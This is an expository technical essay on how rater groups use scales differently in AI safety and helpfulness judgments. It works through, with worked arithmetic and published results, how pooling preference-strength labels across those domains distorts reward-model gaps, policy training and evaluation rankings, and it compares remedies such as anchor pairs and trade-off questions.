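Separating a group's rating habits from those of its individual members requires many people to judge the same items. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides such judgments for conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In one part, 104 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. Another part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other concerns, so their answers show where they draw the line between safe and unsafe, but not how they distinguish degrees of safety within each category.

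Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings with a cumulative model that has a separate term for each rater and each conversation. On the model's underlying scale, the standard deviation was 0.81 between raters and 0.87 between conversations, in units of noise, so ratings depended almost as much on the rater as on the conversation. Before the model included race, gender, age and education, the standard deviation between raters was 0.85, so these characteristics accounted for little of the variation between individuals.

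South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. The effect of race also depended on how harmful experts considered the conversation. For Indigenous raters, the chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters it rose by only 11 percentage points. If Indigenous raters differed only in having a lower threshold for "unsafe", their answers would shift by the same amount on the model's scale at every degree of harm. The shift grew with the degree of harm, so they probably perceived a larger difference between mild and severe content. That larger difference would also affect comparisons, whereas a constant shift would not. However, the data included only 10 Indigenous raters.

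Homan and colleagues combined all the harm types into one answer, which was "unsafe" if a rater objected on any ground. Their model therefore can't show whether a group's threshold for bias differs from its threshold for violence.

Recruitment seems to have made less difference than raters' individual habits. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) had two separately recruited pools judge the 990 conversations and found no significant difference between the pools. Nineteen people took part again four months later. Eleven of them contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, including one who did so 3,199 times. But both pools used the same questions and the same form, whereas developers usually give helpfulness and safety raters different guides.

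### Thresholds or values?

A threshold shift changes how strong an answer a person gives but not how they order the items, whereas a difference in values changes which item they consider worse or which kind of harm counts for more.

The clearest example of a threshold shift comes from a political survey. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) estimates thresholds for Black and White respondents in a single model. On all four questions about raising children, the thresholds were 0.30 to 0.55 lower for Black respondents, so they were more likely than White respondents with the same underlying level of authoritarianism to choose the authoritarian answer. The estimate depends on the other questions the model uses as anchors.

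The gap between Black and White raters of AI-generated images in *Just a strange pic* (2025) looks more like a difference in values or experience than a general habit of giving high scores. Raters scored how harmful each image was to themselves and to others. Black raters' average was 0.39 points higher than White raters' for harm to themselves, but only 0.19 points higher for harm to others. A habit of giving high scores would have raised both averages by about the same amount.

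A conversation in the DICES data also supports this. Someone suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. 70% of Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues did not find that Black raters were clearly more likely to answer "unsafe" in general, so a lower overall threshold doesn't explain the gap. They suggest that it reflects the history of racist violence against Black Americans. However, this is a single conversation that they chose as an illustration.

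Other cases are harder to classify. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's responses on mental health. They agreed poorly on every criterion, and on boundaries and ethical disclaimers they agreed less than chance would predict (−0.20). The study attributes this to different clinical frameworks, which would make it a difference in values. But experts who ranked the responses identically could produce the same negative figure if each used a different part of the scale. Having the experts compare pairs of responses would help distinguish these explanations, because differences in how high or low each expert rates overall would cancel out.

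International data have a similar ambiguity. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) found that people from countries that score higher on individualism or on avoiding uncertainty reported more offensiveness. Values could explain this, but so could national response styles. *D3CODE* (2024) allows a closer test because it collected raters' moral values along with their offensiveness labels. However, it removed people who found any offence in its harmless test sentences, which may have excluded some with genuinely low thresholds.

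The stable differences in severity between the hate speech raters are best understood as threshold shifts, and so are habits of favouring or avoiding the ends of a scale. Only these habits would much affect preference-strength labels. The group differences that Mishra and colleagues reported can't be classified this way. A group's scores may track a reference poorly because the group ranks harms differently, leaves part of the scale unused or recognises harms that the reference overlooks. The differences between bias, sexual content and violence are just as ambiguous, because the images and guidelines changed along with the type of harm.

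## What happens when labels with different meanings are pooled?

To train a reward model, developers convert each preference-strength label into a number. If safety and helpfulness raters use "much better" for differences of different sizes, pooling their labels introduces an error that depends on where that number enters the training loss. The three common losses each produce a different error.

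### Three ways to use the strength

The plain Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is $-\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the reward gap in favour of the chosen response. It ignores strength. The alternatives are:

| Loss | Formula | Role of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(g - m)$ | A stronger label has a larger $m$, which the gap has to exceed |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(g)$ | A stronger label has a larger $m$, so the pair counts for more |
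| Soft-label | $-z\log\sigma(g) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-g)$ | A stronger label has a target probability $z$ closer to 1 |

Touvron and colleagues used the margin loss for Llama 2, and Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss with HelpSteer2-Preference. The soft-label loss here is the version Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*.

To find the scores each loss leads to, suppose each domain has many similar pairs. Raters call one response "much better" in every pair, and a share $p$ of their judgments favour response A. Let $p$ be 94.3% for safety and 80.7% for helpfulness. These are the accuracies of Meta's two reward models on "significantly better" pairs, treated here as if they were rates of agreement between raters.

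Under plain Bradley-Terry, the average loss is $-p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$. It is smallest when $\sigma(g) = p$, which means $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This gives a gap of 2.81 for safety and 1.43 for helpfulness. The model learns different gaps for the two domains because the loss depends only on which response wins.

With a margin, the slope is zero when

$$p\,\sigma(m - g) = (1-p)\,\sigma(m + g)$$

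For a large margin, $\sigma(m+g)$ is close to 1, and the solution is approximately

$$g \approx m + \log\frac{2p-1}{1-p}$$

With a margin of 3, the safety gap is 5.74 and the helpfulness gap is 4.16. The margin adds nearly the same amount to each (2.9 and 2.7), although the raters' choices suggest differences of quite unequal size. The safety gap was about twice the helpfulness gap and is now only 1.4 times as large. The gaps also no longer predict how often raters agree. The helpfulness gap of 4.16 implies that 98% of judgments favour response A, but the true figure is 81%.

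Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that $\sigma(g - m)$ is the probability that a noisy difference between the two responses exceeds $m$. In the cumulative logit model, that is the probability of a label above a threshold at $m$. A developer who gives "much better" a margin of 3 in every domain therefore assumes that the label starts at 3 in every domain. Suppose the thresholds were really 2.4 for helpfulness and 1.6 for safety, as in the running example. At 80.7% agreement, margins equal to those thresholds would give gaps of 3.56 for helpfulness and 2.77 for safety, while the common margin gives 4.16 for both.

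The scaled loss multiplies both terms of the average loss by the same $m$, which cancels when the slope is set to zero, so the gaps stay at 2.81 and 1.43. This holds only if the model can fit each kind of pair separately and the strength is the same whichever response wins. The second condition fails if, for example, 80% of raters call A "much better" (weight 3) and 20% call B "slightly better" (weight 1). The votes for A then carry 92% of the weight, and the gap rises from 1.39 to 2.48.

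Real reward models can't fit everything, so the weights also determine which errors they avoid. Suppose that 80% of safety raters prefer an answer with a long warning, 80% of helpfulness raters prefer the same answer without it, and the model has to give the warning a single value. With equal numbers of pairs and equal weights, that value is 0. If the safety raters say "much better" and the helpfulness raters say "slightly better", the weights are 3 and 1, and the value becomes +0.62. If the labels are swapped, it becomes −0.62. The raters prefer the same answers in all three cases. If the safety raters used the stronger label only because their threshold for it was lower, the model has learned to value caution because of a difference in how raters use the labels.

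Soft labels give both domains the same target. If "much better" means $z = 0.9$, the best gap in both is $\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}$, or 2.20, which is too small for the safety pairs and too large for the helpfulness pairs. This assumes that each label summarises the judgments of many raters, so that every similar pair has the same label in the same direction. If the developer applies the target to each rater's own choice, disagreement between raters lowers the best gaps to 1.77 for safety and 1.08 for helpfulness, both below their Bradley-Terry values.

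| Loss for "much better" | Safety gap (94.3% agree) | Helpfulness gap (80.7% agree) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 2.81 | 1.43 |
| Margin of 1 | 3.75 | 2.21 |
| Margin of 3 | 5.74 | 4.16 |
| Scaled by 3 | 2.81 | 1.43 |
| Soft label of 0.9, one consensus label | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Liu and colleagues state that their loss is based on the assumption that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population preferring the first response. They suggest writing this into the raters' guide, so that "slightly better" would mean that 75% of people prefer that response. If raters could follow it, such a guide would give safety and helpfulness labels the same unit. But that unit would measure how many people agree, so a response recommending a fatal dose and one with a messy paragraph could get the same label if 95% of people preferred the alternative in each case.

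### What the losses did in practice

In 2023, Meta tested margins only on the helpfulness model. The small margins ranged from 0 to 1 across the four labels, and the large margins from 0 to 3. The table shows accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs.

| Label | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
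| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gain is half a point overall and 1.6 points in the top rating category. Touvron and colleagues also found that margins, especially large ones, had the side effect of pushing scores towards two extremes, and they warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change. The experiment covered only one domain, so it didn't test whether a common margin suits two.

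Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the improvement from it shrank as the amount of data grew. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team still used strength labels, treating "significantly better" and "better" as the same and discarding the weaker labels.

Discarding judgments below a certain label also pools the labels, because it applies the same cutoff to safety and helpfulness. In the running example, where every pair has a reward gap of 1.5, raters say at least "better" in 64% of helpfulness judgments and 70% of safety judgments, counting both directions. If a developer started with equal numbers of each and applied the cutoff at "better", the remaining pool would be 52% safety, a small change. Raters say "much better" in 31% of helpfulness judgments and 52% of safety judgments, so keeping only those would make the pool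 63% safety.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared more loss functions. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2-Preference, both from scratch and starting from a model that already predicted helpfulness scores, and evaluated them on RewardBench.

| Loss | From scratch: overall | From scratch: safety | Pre-trained on scores: overall | Pre-trained on scores: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 93.7 |
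| Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 93.0 | 94.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 | 93.7 | 94.3 |

They attribute the scaled loss's lead to the margin penalising correct predictions. If the model already scores the better response 1 point higher and the label is "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model scores the worse response 3 points higher, with the same label, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15. They add that raters make more mistakes on slight preferences, which the scaled loss weights less.

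A lead of about one point is modest, and the team chose among several saved versions of each model by their scores on the same benchmark. The ranking of losses may also not be stable, since margins rank first on safety when models are trained from scratch but third on some other categories. More importantly, the training data contained no unsafe content, so the comparison shows how the losses use strength labels from one kind of judgment, but not how they behave when labels from a second kind are added.

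### Margins without human labels

Some recent methods learn or compute the size of the margin rather than having raters set it. Afsharrad and colleagues learn thresholds along with the rewards. In *LEGEND*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2025) compute margins specifically for safety. They collect harmful and harmless answers to the same dangerous questions and feed them to a language model. The average difference between the model's internal representations of the two kinds of answer gives a "safety direction". They then measure how far apart the responses in each new pair lie along that direction, sort the pairs into ten bins of equal size, and assign margins from 0.1 for the lowest bin to 1 for the highest.

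Across four reward models, these margins raised accuracy by an average of 2.05 percentage points on one safety dataset and 2.34 on another, though individual gains ranged from 0.17 to 5.39. A margin of 1 means that a pair is in the top tenth of its own dataset, whatever that dataset contains. In a collection of near-identical refusals, even the top tenth could differ only trivially. If a developer built helpfulness margins in the same way, a given margin would mark the same rank in both datasets, but the underlying differences could vary greatly in size. Assigning margins by rank in this way applies the frequency half of Parducci's range-frequency theory.

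Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, do something similar for role-playing chatbots. Their margin measures how much more likely the reward model is to write the chosen reply than the rejected one. It adjusts during training and needs no strength labels, but it has no fixed meaning outside the model that produced it.

### From the reward to the policy

Developers then use the scores to train the chat model, or policy. The usual aim is to raise the average reward while staying close to the original model, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away. For two responses to the same prompt, the ideal result multiplies their relative probability by

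$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

Small errors in the reward can therefore become large ones in behaviour. In the long-warning example, the unequal labels made the warning worth 0.62 in reward. With $\beta = 0.2$, a policy that had included the warning half the time would now include it 96% of the time.

If pooling stretches every reward in one domain, the policy still moves towards the same responses there, but it moves further from the original model. In the formula, doubling all the rewards on safety prompts has the same effect as halving $\beta$ for those prompts.

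Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta$ times the log of the factor by which training changes a response's probability as the reward, so the earlier calculations still apply. Amini and colleagues add a margin, which they call an offset, based on the difference between the two responses' scores. When they steered a model towards positive film reviews, the offset version accounted for 66% to 100% of the best available trade-offs between reward and distance from the original model. All the offsets in that test came from one scoring function, so they were in the same unit.

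With pooled human labels, an offset can greatly raise the target that DPO trains toward. At 80.7% agreement and $\beta = 0.2$, the target for plain DPO is to multiply the relative probability of the preferred response by about 1,300. An offset of 3 raises that to about a billion. Training stops long before reaching either target, but the higher one keeps pushing the relative probability up for longer. Wang and colleagues compared plain, margin and scaled versions of DPO on HelpSteer2-Preference. The three scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points.

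Many developers now use methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and standardises their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward for that prompt and $s_r$ is the standard deviation. If pooling changes every reward for the prompt from $r$ to $ar + b$, with $a$ positive, the average becomes $a\bar r + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a s_r$, so $a$ and $b$ cancel. A stretch that is the same across a whole domain therefore disappears, as long as each prompt belongs to one domain.

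Many prompts involve both helpfulness and safety, such as a question about how much of a painkiller to take with a cold remedy. Suppose the reward for a response is $H + wS$, where $H$ is helpfulness, $S$ is safety and $w$ is their relative weight. Pooling the labels can raise $w$ if safety raters use strong labels, such as "much better", for smaller differences than helpfulness raters do.

| Response | $H$ | $S$ | Reward, $w = 1$ | Standardised | Reward, $w = 2$ | Standardised |
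|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose with no warning | 4 | 0 | 4 | −0.71 | 4 | −1.37 |
| Dose with a warning | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.41 | 7 | 0.39 |
| Refusal | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.71 | 8 | 0.98 |

Training favours the dose with a warning at $w = 1$ and the refusal at $w = 2$. Standardising doesn't undo this change, because the three rewards have moved by different amounts. But doubling all three rewards in the $w = 1$ column would leave the standardised values unchanged.

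Standardising rewards across a whole batch of prompts is a weaker correction still. It removes stretching that affects the entire batch, but if only the safety prompts have stretched rewards, those rewards remain stretched relative to the others.

Even when safety and helpfulness have separate reward models, their scores can still end up being compared. For Llama 2, Meta used the safety model's score when a prompt was flagged as risky or when that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness model's score otherwise. On an unflagged prompt, an unsafe response that the safety model scores 0.14 would therefore earn a higher reward than a harmless but useless response that the helpfulness model scores 0.10. This happens because the rule treats the two models' scores as comparable, though nobody had put them on a common scale.

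Unequal weights also arise within safety. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, score responses on ten safety rules, such as privacy and discrimination, and combine the scores into one reward. They weight each rule in proportion to $e^{-E/2}$, where $E$ is the entropy of its scores, a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the scale. Rules with lower entropy get more weight because they predicted human preferences better. On one dataset, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.96.

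The spread of scores depends on the rule, the material and how the rater uses the scale. Suppose 95% of responses get the top score on one rule and the rest share a single lower score, while scores on another rule spread evenly over five levels. The first rule gets about twice the weight. Its scores could be clustered because the rule is clear or because that type of harm seldom came up. Whatever the cause, the extra weight applies within each prompt, where standardising can't remove it.

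### When the domain is hidden

Pooling can cause problems even if a developer discards the strength labels and keeps only which response won. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the model's training data. If a developer merges helpfulness and safety comparisons without marking their source, which of the two a rater was judging becomes hidden context.

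When labels with different meanings are pooled, ordinary preference learning provably ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an option wins against each alternative. This result assumes that raters compare every pair of options equally often.

Suppose 60% of the comparisons come from helpfulness raters and 40% from safety raters, and each group is unanimous. The helpfulness raters rank a direct answer first, a careful answer second and a refusal last. The safety raters rank the careful answer first, the refusal second and the direct answer last.

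| Response | Against direct | Against careful | Against refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Careful answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The careful answer ranks first, although 60% of raters prefer the direct one. If the dataset had contained no refusals, the direct answer would have ranked first. The order of two responses therefore depends on which other responses are in the dataset.

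The count also doesn't measure how much is at stake. With only the direct and careful answers, the model gives the direct one a lead of 0.41 whether the safety raters think it slightly careless or think it could kill someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with averaging the underlying values, where a large loss for a minority can outweigh a small gain for the majority.

Strength labels could supply the missing information. If the helpfulness raters say "slightly better" and the safety raters say "much better", a scaled loss with weights 1 and 3 gives the careful answer two thirds of the total weight, and it wins by 0.69. That is an improvement if "much better" marks a difference three times as large in this comparison, but if the safety raters just have a low threshold for using the label, the minority gets extra weight for no reason. Discarding the labels avoids that risk but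 treats every preference as equally strong.

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the model estimate a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range is a sign to the developer that raters may have been answering different questions.

### Rank reversals in evaluation

When developers use strength labels to compare finished systems, they calculate the result directly from the labels, without a model, so the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose raters compare each of two systems with the same baseline on 100 helpfulness prompts and 100 safety prompts. "Better" scores 2, "much better" scores 3, and any comparison not listed is a tie.

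| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness wins | 35 "much better" | 40 "better" |
| Safety wins | 40 "better" | 40 "much better" |
| Total, "much better" = 3 in both domains | 185 | 200 |
| Total, "much better" = 2 in safety only | 185 | 160 |
| Total, "much better" = 2 in both domains | 150 | 160 |

Q leads if "much better" has the same value in both domains, whether 3 or 2. P leads if safety raters say "much better" about differences that helpfulness raters would call "better". If only the safety value is lowered from 3, P overtakes Q at about 2.6.

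In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates, and tested whether re-spacing the answer scale could reverse each result. About 60% of results could change sign if any re-spacing that kept the answers in order was allowed, but that fell to about 25% when they allowed only re-spacings that seemed plausible from experiments on how people use such scales.

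Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure of re-spacing runs from 0, when all the steps between labels are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole scale. Scoring "much better" at 2.6 on a seven-label scale gives about 0.09. They describe a value of 0.1 as 10% non-linear, and transformations of that size stay close to a straight line. Such a small change is enough to reverse the result here because the two systems were close to begin with. Precisely estimated effects in the survey data were also much harder to reverse.

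In their findings, the signs of effects were more robust than the ratios between them. The ratios, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, varied substantially even under plausible re-spacings. A developer who wants to know how much helpfulness to give up for a safer system is asking for a ratio of the same kind.

Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people's use of the scales was close to linear and that extreme departures were rare, which is encouraging for those who pool. But this finding concerns the spacing of answers on a single scale. They set aside the separate question of whether two groups mean the same thing by an answer. That question matters in the example above, where P overtakes Q only because the re-spacing applies to one domain.

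Some AI benchmarks give strong wins a set weight in their scores. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) gives 1 point for a "much better" response and half a point for a "slightly better" one. Arena-Hard counts a strong win as three ordinary ones. Both use a language model as the judge, so different rater pools aren't an issue, but the judge may still apply different standards to coding and to creative writing. WildBench's factor of 2 and Arena-Hard's factor of 3 also differ by about as much as P and Q do.

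When Meta evaluated Llama 2, its raters compared systems on a seven-label scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Touvron and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting only wins, ties and losses. Counted this way, Q beats P by 80 to 75 however anyone scores the labels. But a system with 80 trivial wins would look the same as Q.

### The case for pooling

Preference data is expensive, and reward models benefit from more of it. Meta's reward models were still improving after the company had collected over a million comparisons. A developer with a few thousand safety labels would lose a lot by not combining them with a much larger helpfulness set.

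Training data from one domain also seems to help with the other. After trying many mixtures, Touvron and colleagues trained the safety model on about 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe. They also kept public datasets in the mix because they saw no harm from doing so. On safety pairs, the helpfulness model was only 1.7 points less accurate than the safety model. The safety model transferred poorly, scoring 7 points below the helpfulness model on helpfulness.

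The NVIDIA results support the same conclusion. Reward models trained on comparisons with no unsafe content scored between 90.5 and 94.6 on RewardBench's safety questions. Part of that ability came from the underlying language model, which scored 82.8 when asked to judge the pairs directly, but the helpfulness labels did not impair it.

Handling strength badly also does little measured harm. Margins, scaling and plain Bradley-Terry usually score within about a point of one another, and Afsharrad and colleagues found that moving strength labels by one step barely affected accuracy. A developer could reasonably conclude that a difference in thresholds between domains is a minor problem compared with a shortage of data.

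The weakness of this argument is that nearly all of these tests count how often a model picks the right winner. A common margin that adds 2.9 to one gap and 2.7 to another doesn't change the winner in either pair. The errors described here are in the size of the gaps, so they would show up in the benchmarks only if those included pairs in which one response is safer but less helpful than the other. Feng and colleagues found such a case when they used their safety-trained reward models to pick the best of 32 or 64 responses. The models sometimes chose a harmless response that had nothing to do with the question.

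Pooling is harmless in several common situations. If a developer uses only the winner of each comparison and the prompt makes clear which kind of judgment applies, the thresholds for labels such as "much better" have no effect. If the model compares responses on a single quality, a stretched scale does not change their order, and standardising within each prompt also removes the stretch from training. Pooling is also harmless with a scaled loss if the model is flexible enough to fit each domain's pairs without fitting the other's less well. An evaluation that reports helpfulness and safety separately does not need to convert between their scales.

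Pooling is risky when one number is used for both safety and helpfulness. This happens when a single reward trades caution against usefulness on the same prompt, or when a fixed cutoff for "much better" determines which pairs stay in the training set. A leaderboard that adds up strong wins from every domain carries the same risk, at least when the leading systems are close.

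## How can judgments from different domains be put on a common scale?

A developer who wants one number for both safety and helpfulness has to convert between the two scales. Survey researchers, economists and AI developers have tried several methods, but most solve only part of the problem.

| Remedy | Assumes | Costs | Leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor pairs | Every rater pool sees the same difference in a pair | A few extra labels per rater | How much helpfulness a given amount of safety is worth |
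| Labels defined by consequences | Raters can predict what a response would lead to | A longer guide and slower rating | Whether consequences under one label matter equally |
| Trade-off questions | Raters have a stable exchange rate | A second task, for raters who know both domains | Whose exchange rate to use |
| Separate reward models | The developer can choose a sensible way to combine scores | Two models to train and a rule to tune | Whether the rule values safety correctly |

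### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposes measuring differences in how people use a scale instead of writing questions that everyone reads alike. Respondents rate themselves, then rate several fictional people described in short vignettes. Everyone rates the same fictional people, so differences in those ratings reveal differences in how respondents use the scale.

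One question is how much say a person has in getting the government to address issues that interest them, rated from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"). In one vignette, Alison lacks clean drinking water, but she and her neighbours support a candidate who has promised to fix this and looks likely to win. In another, Moses also lacks clean water, can't vote, and thinks nobody in government cares.

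If the answers were exact measurements, an analyst could correct a self-rating $y$ using the ratings $z_1$ for Moses and $z_2$ for Alison:

$$\mu = \frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

Someone who rates Moses 1, Alison 5 and themselves 3 gets a corrected score of 0.5. Someone else who rates Moses 1, Alison 2 and themselves 2 gets a corrected score of 1. The lower self-rating therefore indicates more political influence. King and colleagues' full model treats the answers as ordered labels and estimates how the thresholds between them vary with people's characteristics.

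Researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in government. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election, yet in the raw answers the Chinese respondents reported having more say. Correcting for differences in how the two groups used the answer scale reversed the order. Among the Chinese respondents, 40% had rated their own influence below that of Moses, a hypothetical person described in the survey.

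The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people apply the same standard to themselves as to the vignettes. It fails if, for example, people who feel inferior to the characters demand more of themselves before answering "a lot of say". The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone perceives the same level in a vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think a vignette is about elections and others think it is about personal connections.

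Both assumptions often fail. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, point out that equivalence can't hold if the perceived distance between two vignettes differs systematically between groups. They rejected both assumptions for older people in England rating their physical and cognitive functioning, although a weaker test did not reject consistency for cognition. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, studied people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. At three of the sites, they tested consistency by comparing the thresholds implied by the vignettes with those implied by measures such as walking speed and memory tests. Both assumptions failed between countries, but equivalence held within some countries.

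Writing better vignettes can't fully solve this. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* reports that more detail helps readers understand a vignette in the same way, but can also make the character less like them, so they may judge the character by a different standard.

### Anchor pairs

For preference-strength labels, a developer can replace the vignettes with anchor pairs and mix them into every rater pool's ordinary work. Response consistency is easier to defend here than in surveys, because raters compare two AI responses in both anchor pairs and ordinary pairs, and they needn't know which pairs are anchors.

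Two anchors with different reward gaps can also distinguish noisy raters from generous ones, which ordinary labels often can't. Suppose the gaps are 1 and 3 in every pool, and many raters judge each anchor.

| Safety pool | Threshold for "much better" | Noise | "Much better", gap 1 | "Much better", gap 3 | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4 | 1 | 20% | 65% | 2 |
| Noisier | 2.4 | 2 | 33% | 57% | 1 |
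| More generous | 1.6 | 1 | 35% | 80% | 2 |

The log-odds rise by $(3-1)/s$ between the anchors, where $s$ is the noise, so a rise half as large means twice the noise. Once the analyst knows the noise, they can calculate the threshold from either anchor.

Anchors work only if both pools of raters see the same differences, and a change of policy can prevent that. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that when researchers relabelled responses from a safety dataset under a stricter policy, the labels changed mainly for responses that presented facts neutrally but could still help someone cause harm. Those changes were systematic, so averaging more raters would not remove them. If two pools work under different policies, the anchors should exclude such borderline responses.

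Anchors add little cost. King and colleagues suggest giving each vignette to only a quarter of the respondents, or using vignettes in only some waves of a repeated survey. A developer could likewise spread the anchors across raters and repeat them every few weeks to check for drift. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends repeating some clear cases, such as a good answer and an off-topic one, to measure how much attentive raters vary. It suggests flagging raters whose answers on those cases differ by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations more than average.

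But anchors can't connect safety to helpfulness, because the two pools judge different qualities even in the same pair, as with the scam email and the refusal. A separate anchor for each domain doesn't help either, unless someone first decides that the two anchors represent equally large differences.

### Labels defined by consequences

A guide can replace words like "much" with observable results. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) defined three levels of harm for the safety dataset *PKU-SafeRLHF*, based on the harm's impact and who would have to respond. People can recover from minor harm on their own. Moderate harm calls for professionals or the government, and severe harm calls for national or international resources.

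The guide gives examples for 19 types of harm but leaves some severity levels empty, listing no severe copyright violation and no minor human trafficking. These gaps discourage raters from judging each case only against others of its kind, which would lead them to call the worst copyright violation "severe".

The levels are still broad. Moderate violence can include a death, while a moderate copyright violation can mean that a business faces a lawsuit over unlicensed software. Both need outside intervention, but few people would consider them equally bad. The guide also has to tell raters how to account for likelihood. For example, vague instructions for poisoning a reservoir would cause severe harm if they worked, but they almost certainly wouldn't work.

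Ji and colleagues' levels apply to single responses. For comparisons, a guide could reserve "much better" for pairs in which the worse response could make someone lose a day's work or need to see a doctor. Raters in both domains could use this definition, but its writer has decided that a lost day and a visit to the doctor are about equally important, which sets an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety. Because that decision is written into the guide, other people can see it and object to it.

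There is some evidence that concrete wording makes a scale easier to apply. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, used software to match written answers to points on a five-point scale. The rate of exact matches was 29 percentage points higher with descriptions in everyday language than with formal wording. But the software compared numerical representations of the texts, so human raters may not benefit as much.

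### Asking raters to trade safety against helpfulness

Neither anchors nor better definitions show how much people would give up in one domain for an improvement in the other, and Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that labels recording only the preferred response can't show this either. Suppose one model gives a safer answer to a medical question and another gives a better-written answer to a history question. Two developers can agree on the better answer to each question but disagree about which question matters more. They would give identical labels but want different models, so no training method that uses only those labels can always satisfy both.

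A direct question can supply what is missing. Raters see a safety pair and a helpfulness pair together and say which improvement matters more. Let $g_S$ and $g_H$ be the reward gaps, $c$ the value of one unit of safety in units of helpfulness, and $u$ the noise in this judgment:

$$P(\text{safety improvement matters more}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c\,g_S - g_H}{u}\right)$$

Raters split evenly when $g_H = c\,g_S$. If they split evenly between a safety gap of 1 and a helpfulness gap of 3, then $c$ is 3. Multiplying the safety thresholds by $c$ puts them on the helpfulness scale:

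| | "Slightly better" | "Better" | "Much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Safety, $c = 1$ | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Safety, $c = 1.5$ | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Safety, $c = 3$ | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

With an exchange rate of 1.5, a difference must be equally important in both domains to count as "much better", but the thresholds for the weaker labels don't match. With a rate of 3, a safety difference must matter twice as much as a helpfulness difference to count as "much better", even though the safety threshold was lower before conversion.

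Whitfill and Slocum asked for amounts of money instead. For over 25,000 pairs of responses, five labelers said how much they would pay to get one response rather than the other. The labelers reported that this took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing a winner. In one test, labelers also chose between two complete models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts selected the model the labeler preferred in 90% of 401 cases, versus 83% for training on winners alone. The gain shows that the amounts carried useful information about trade-offs between prompts, but it doesn't show what the rate between safety and helpfulness should be.

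To make labelers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's dollar amounts by that person's standard deviation. With this method, the same people have to judge both domains. Suppose instead that different people judged each domain, and that the standard deviation was $20 for each safety labeler and $2 for each helpfulness labeler. After the division, both would be 1, and the tenfold difference between the domains would be lost.

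They also need to know whose interests count, because a fraudster would pay for the scam email and the victim would pay to prevent it. Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's preferences as the ones that matter. This makes the question answerable, but the developer's valuation may still be wrong.

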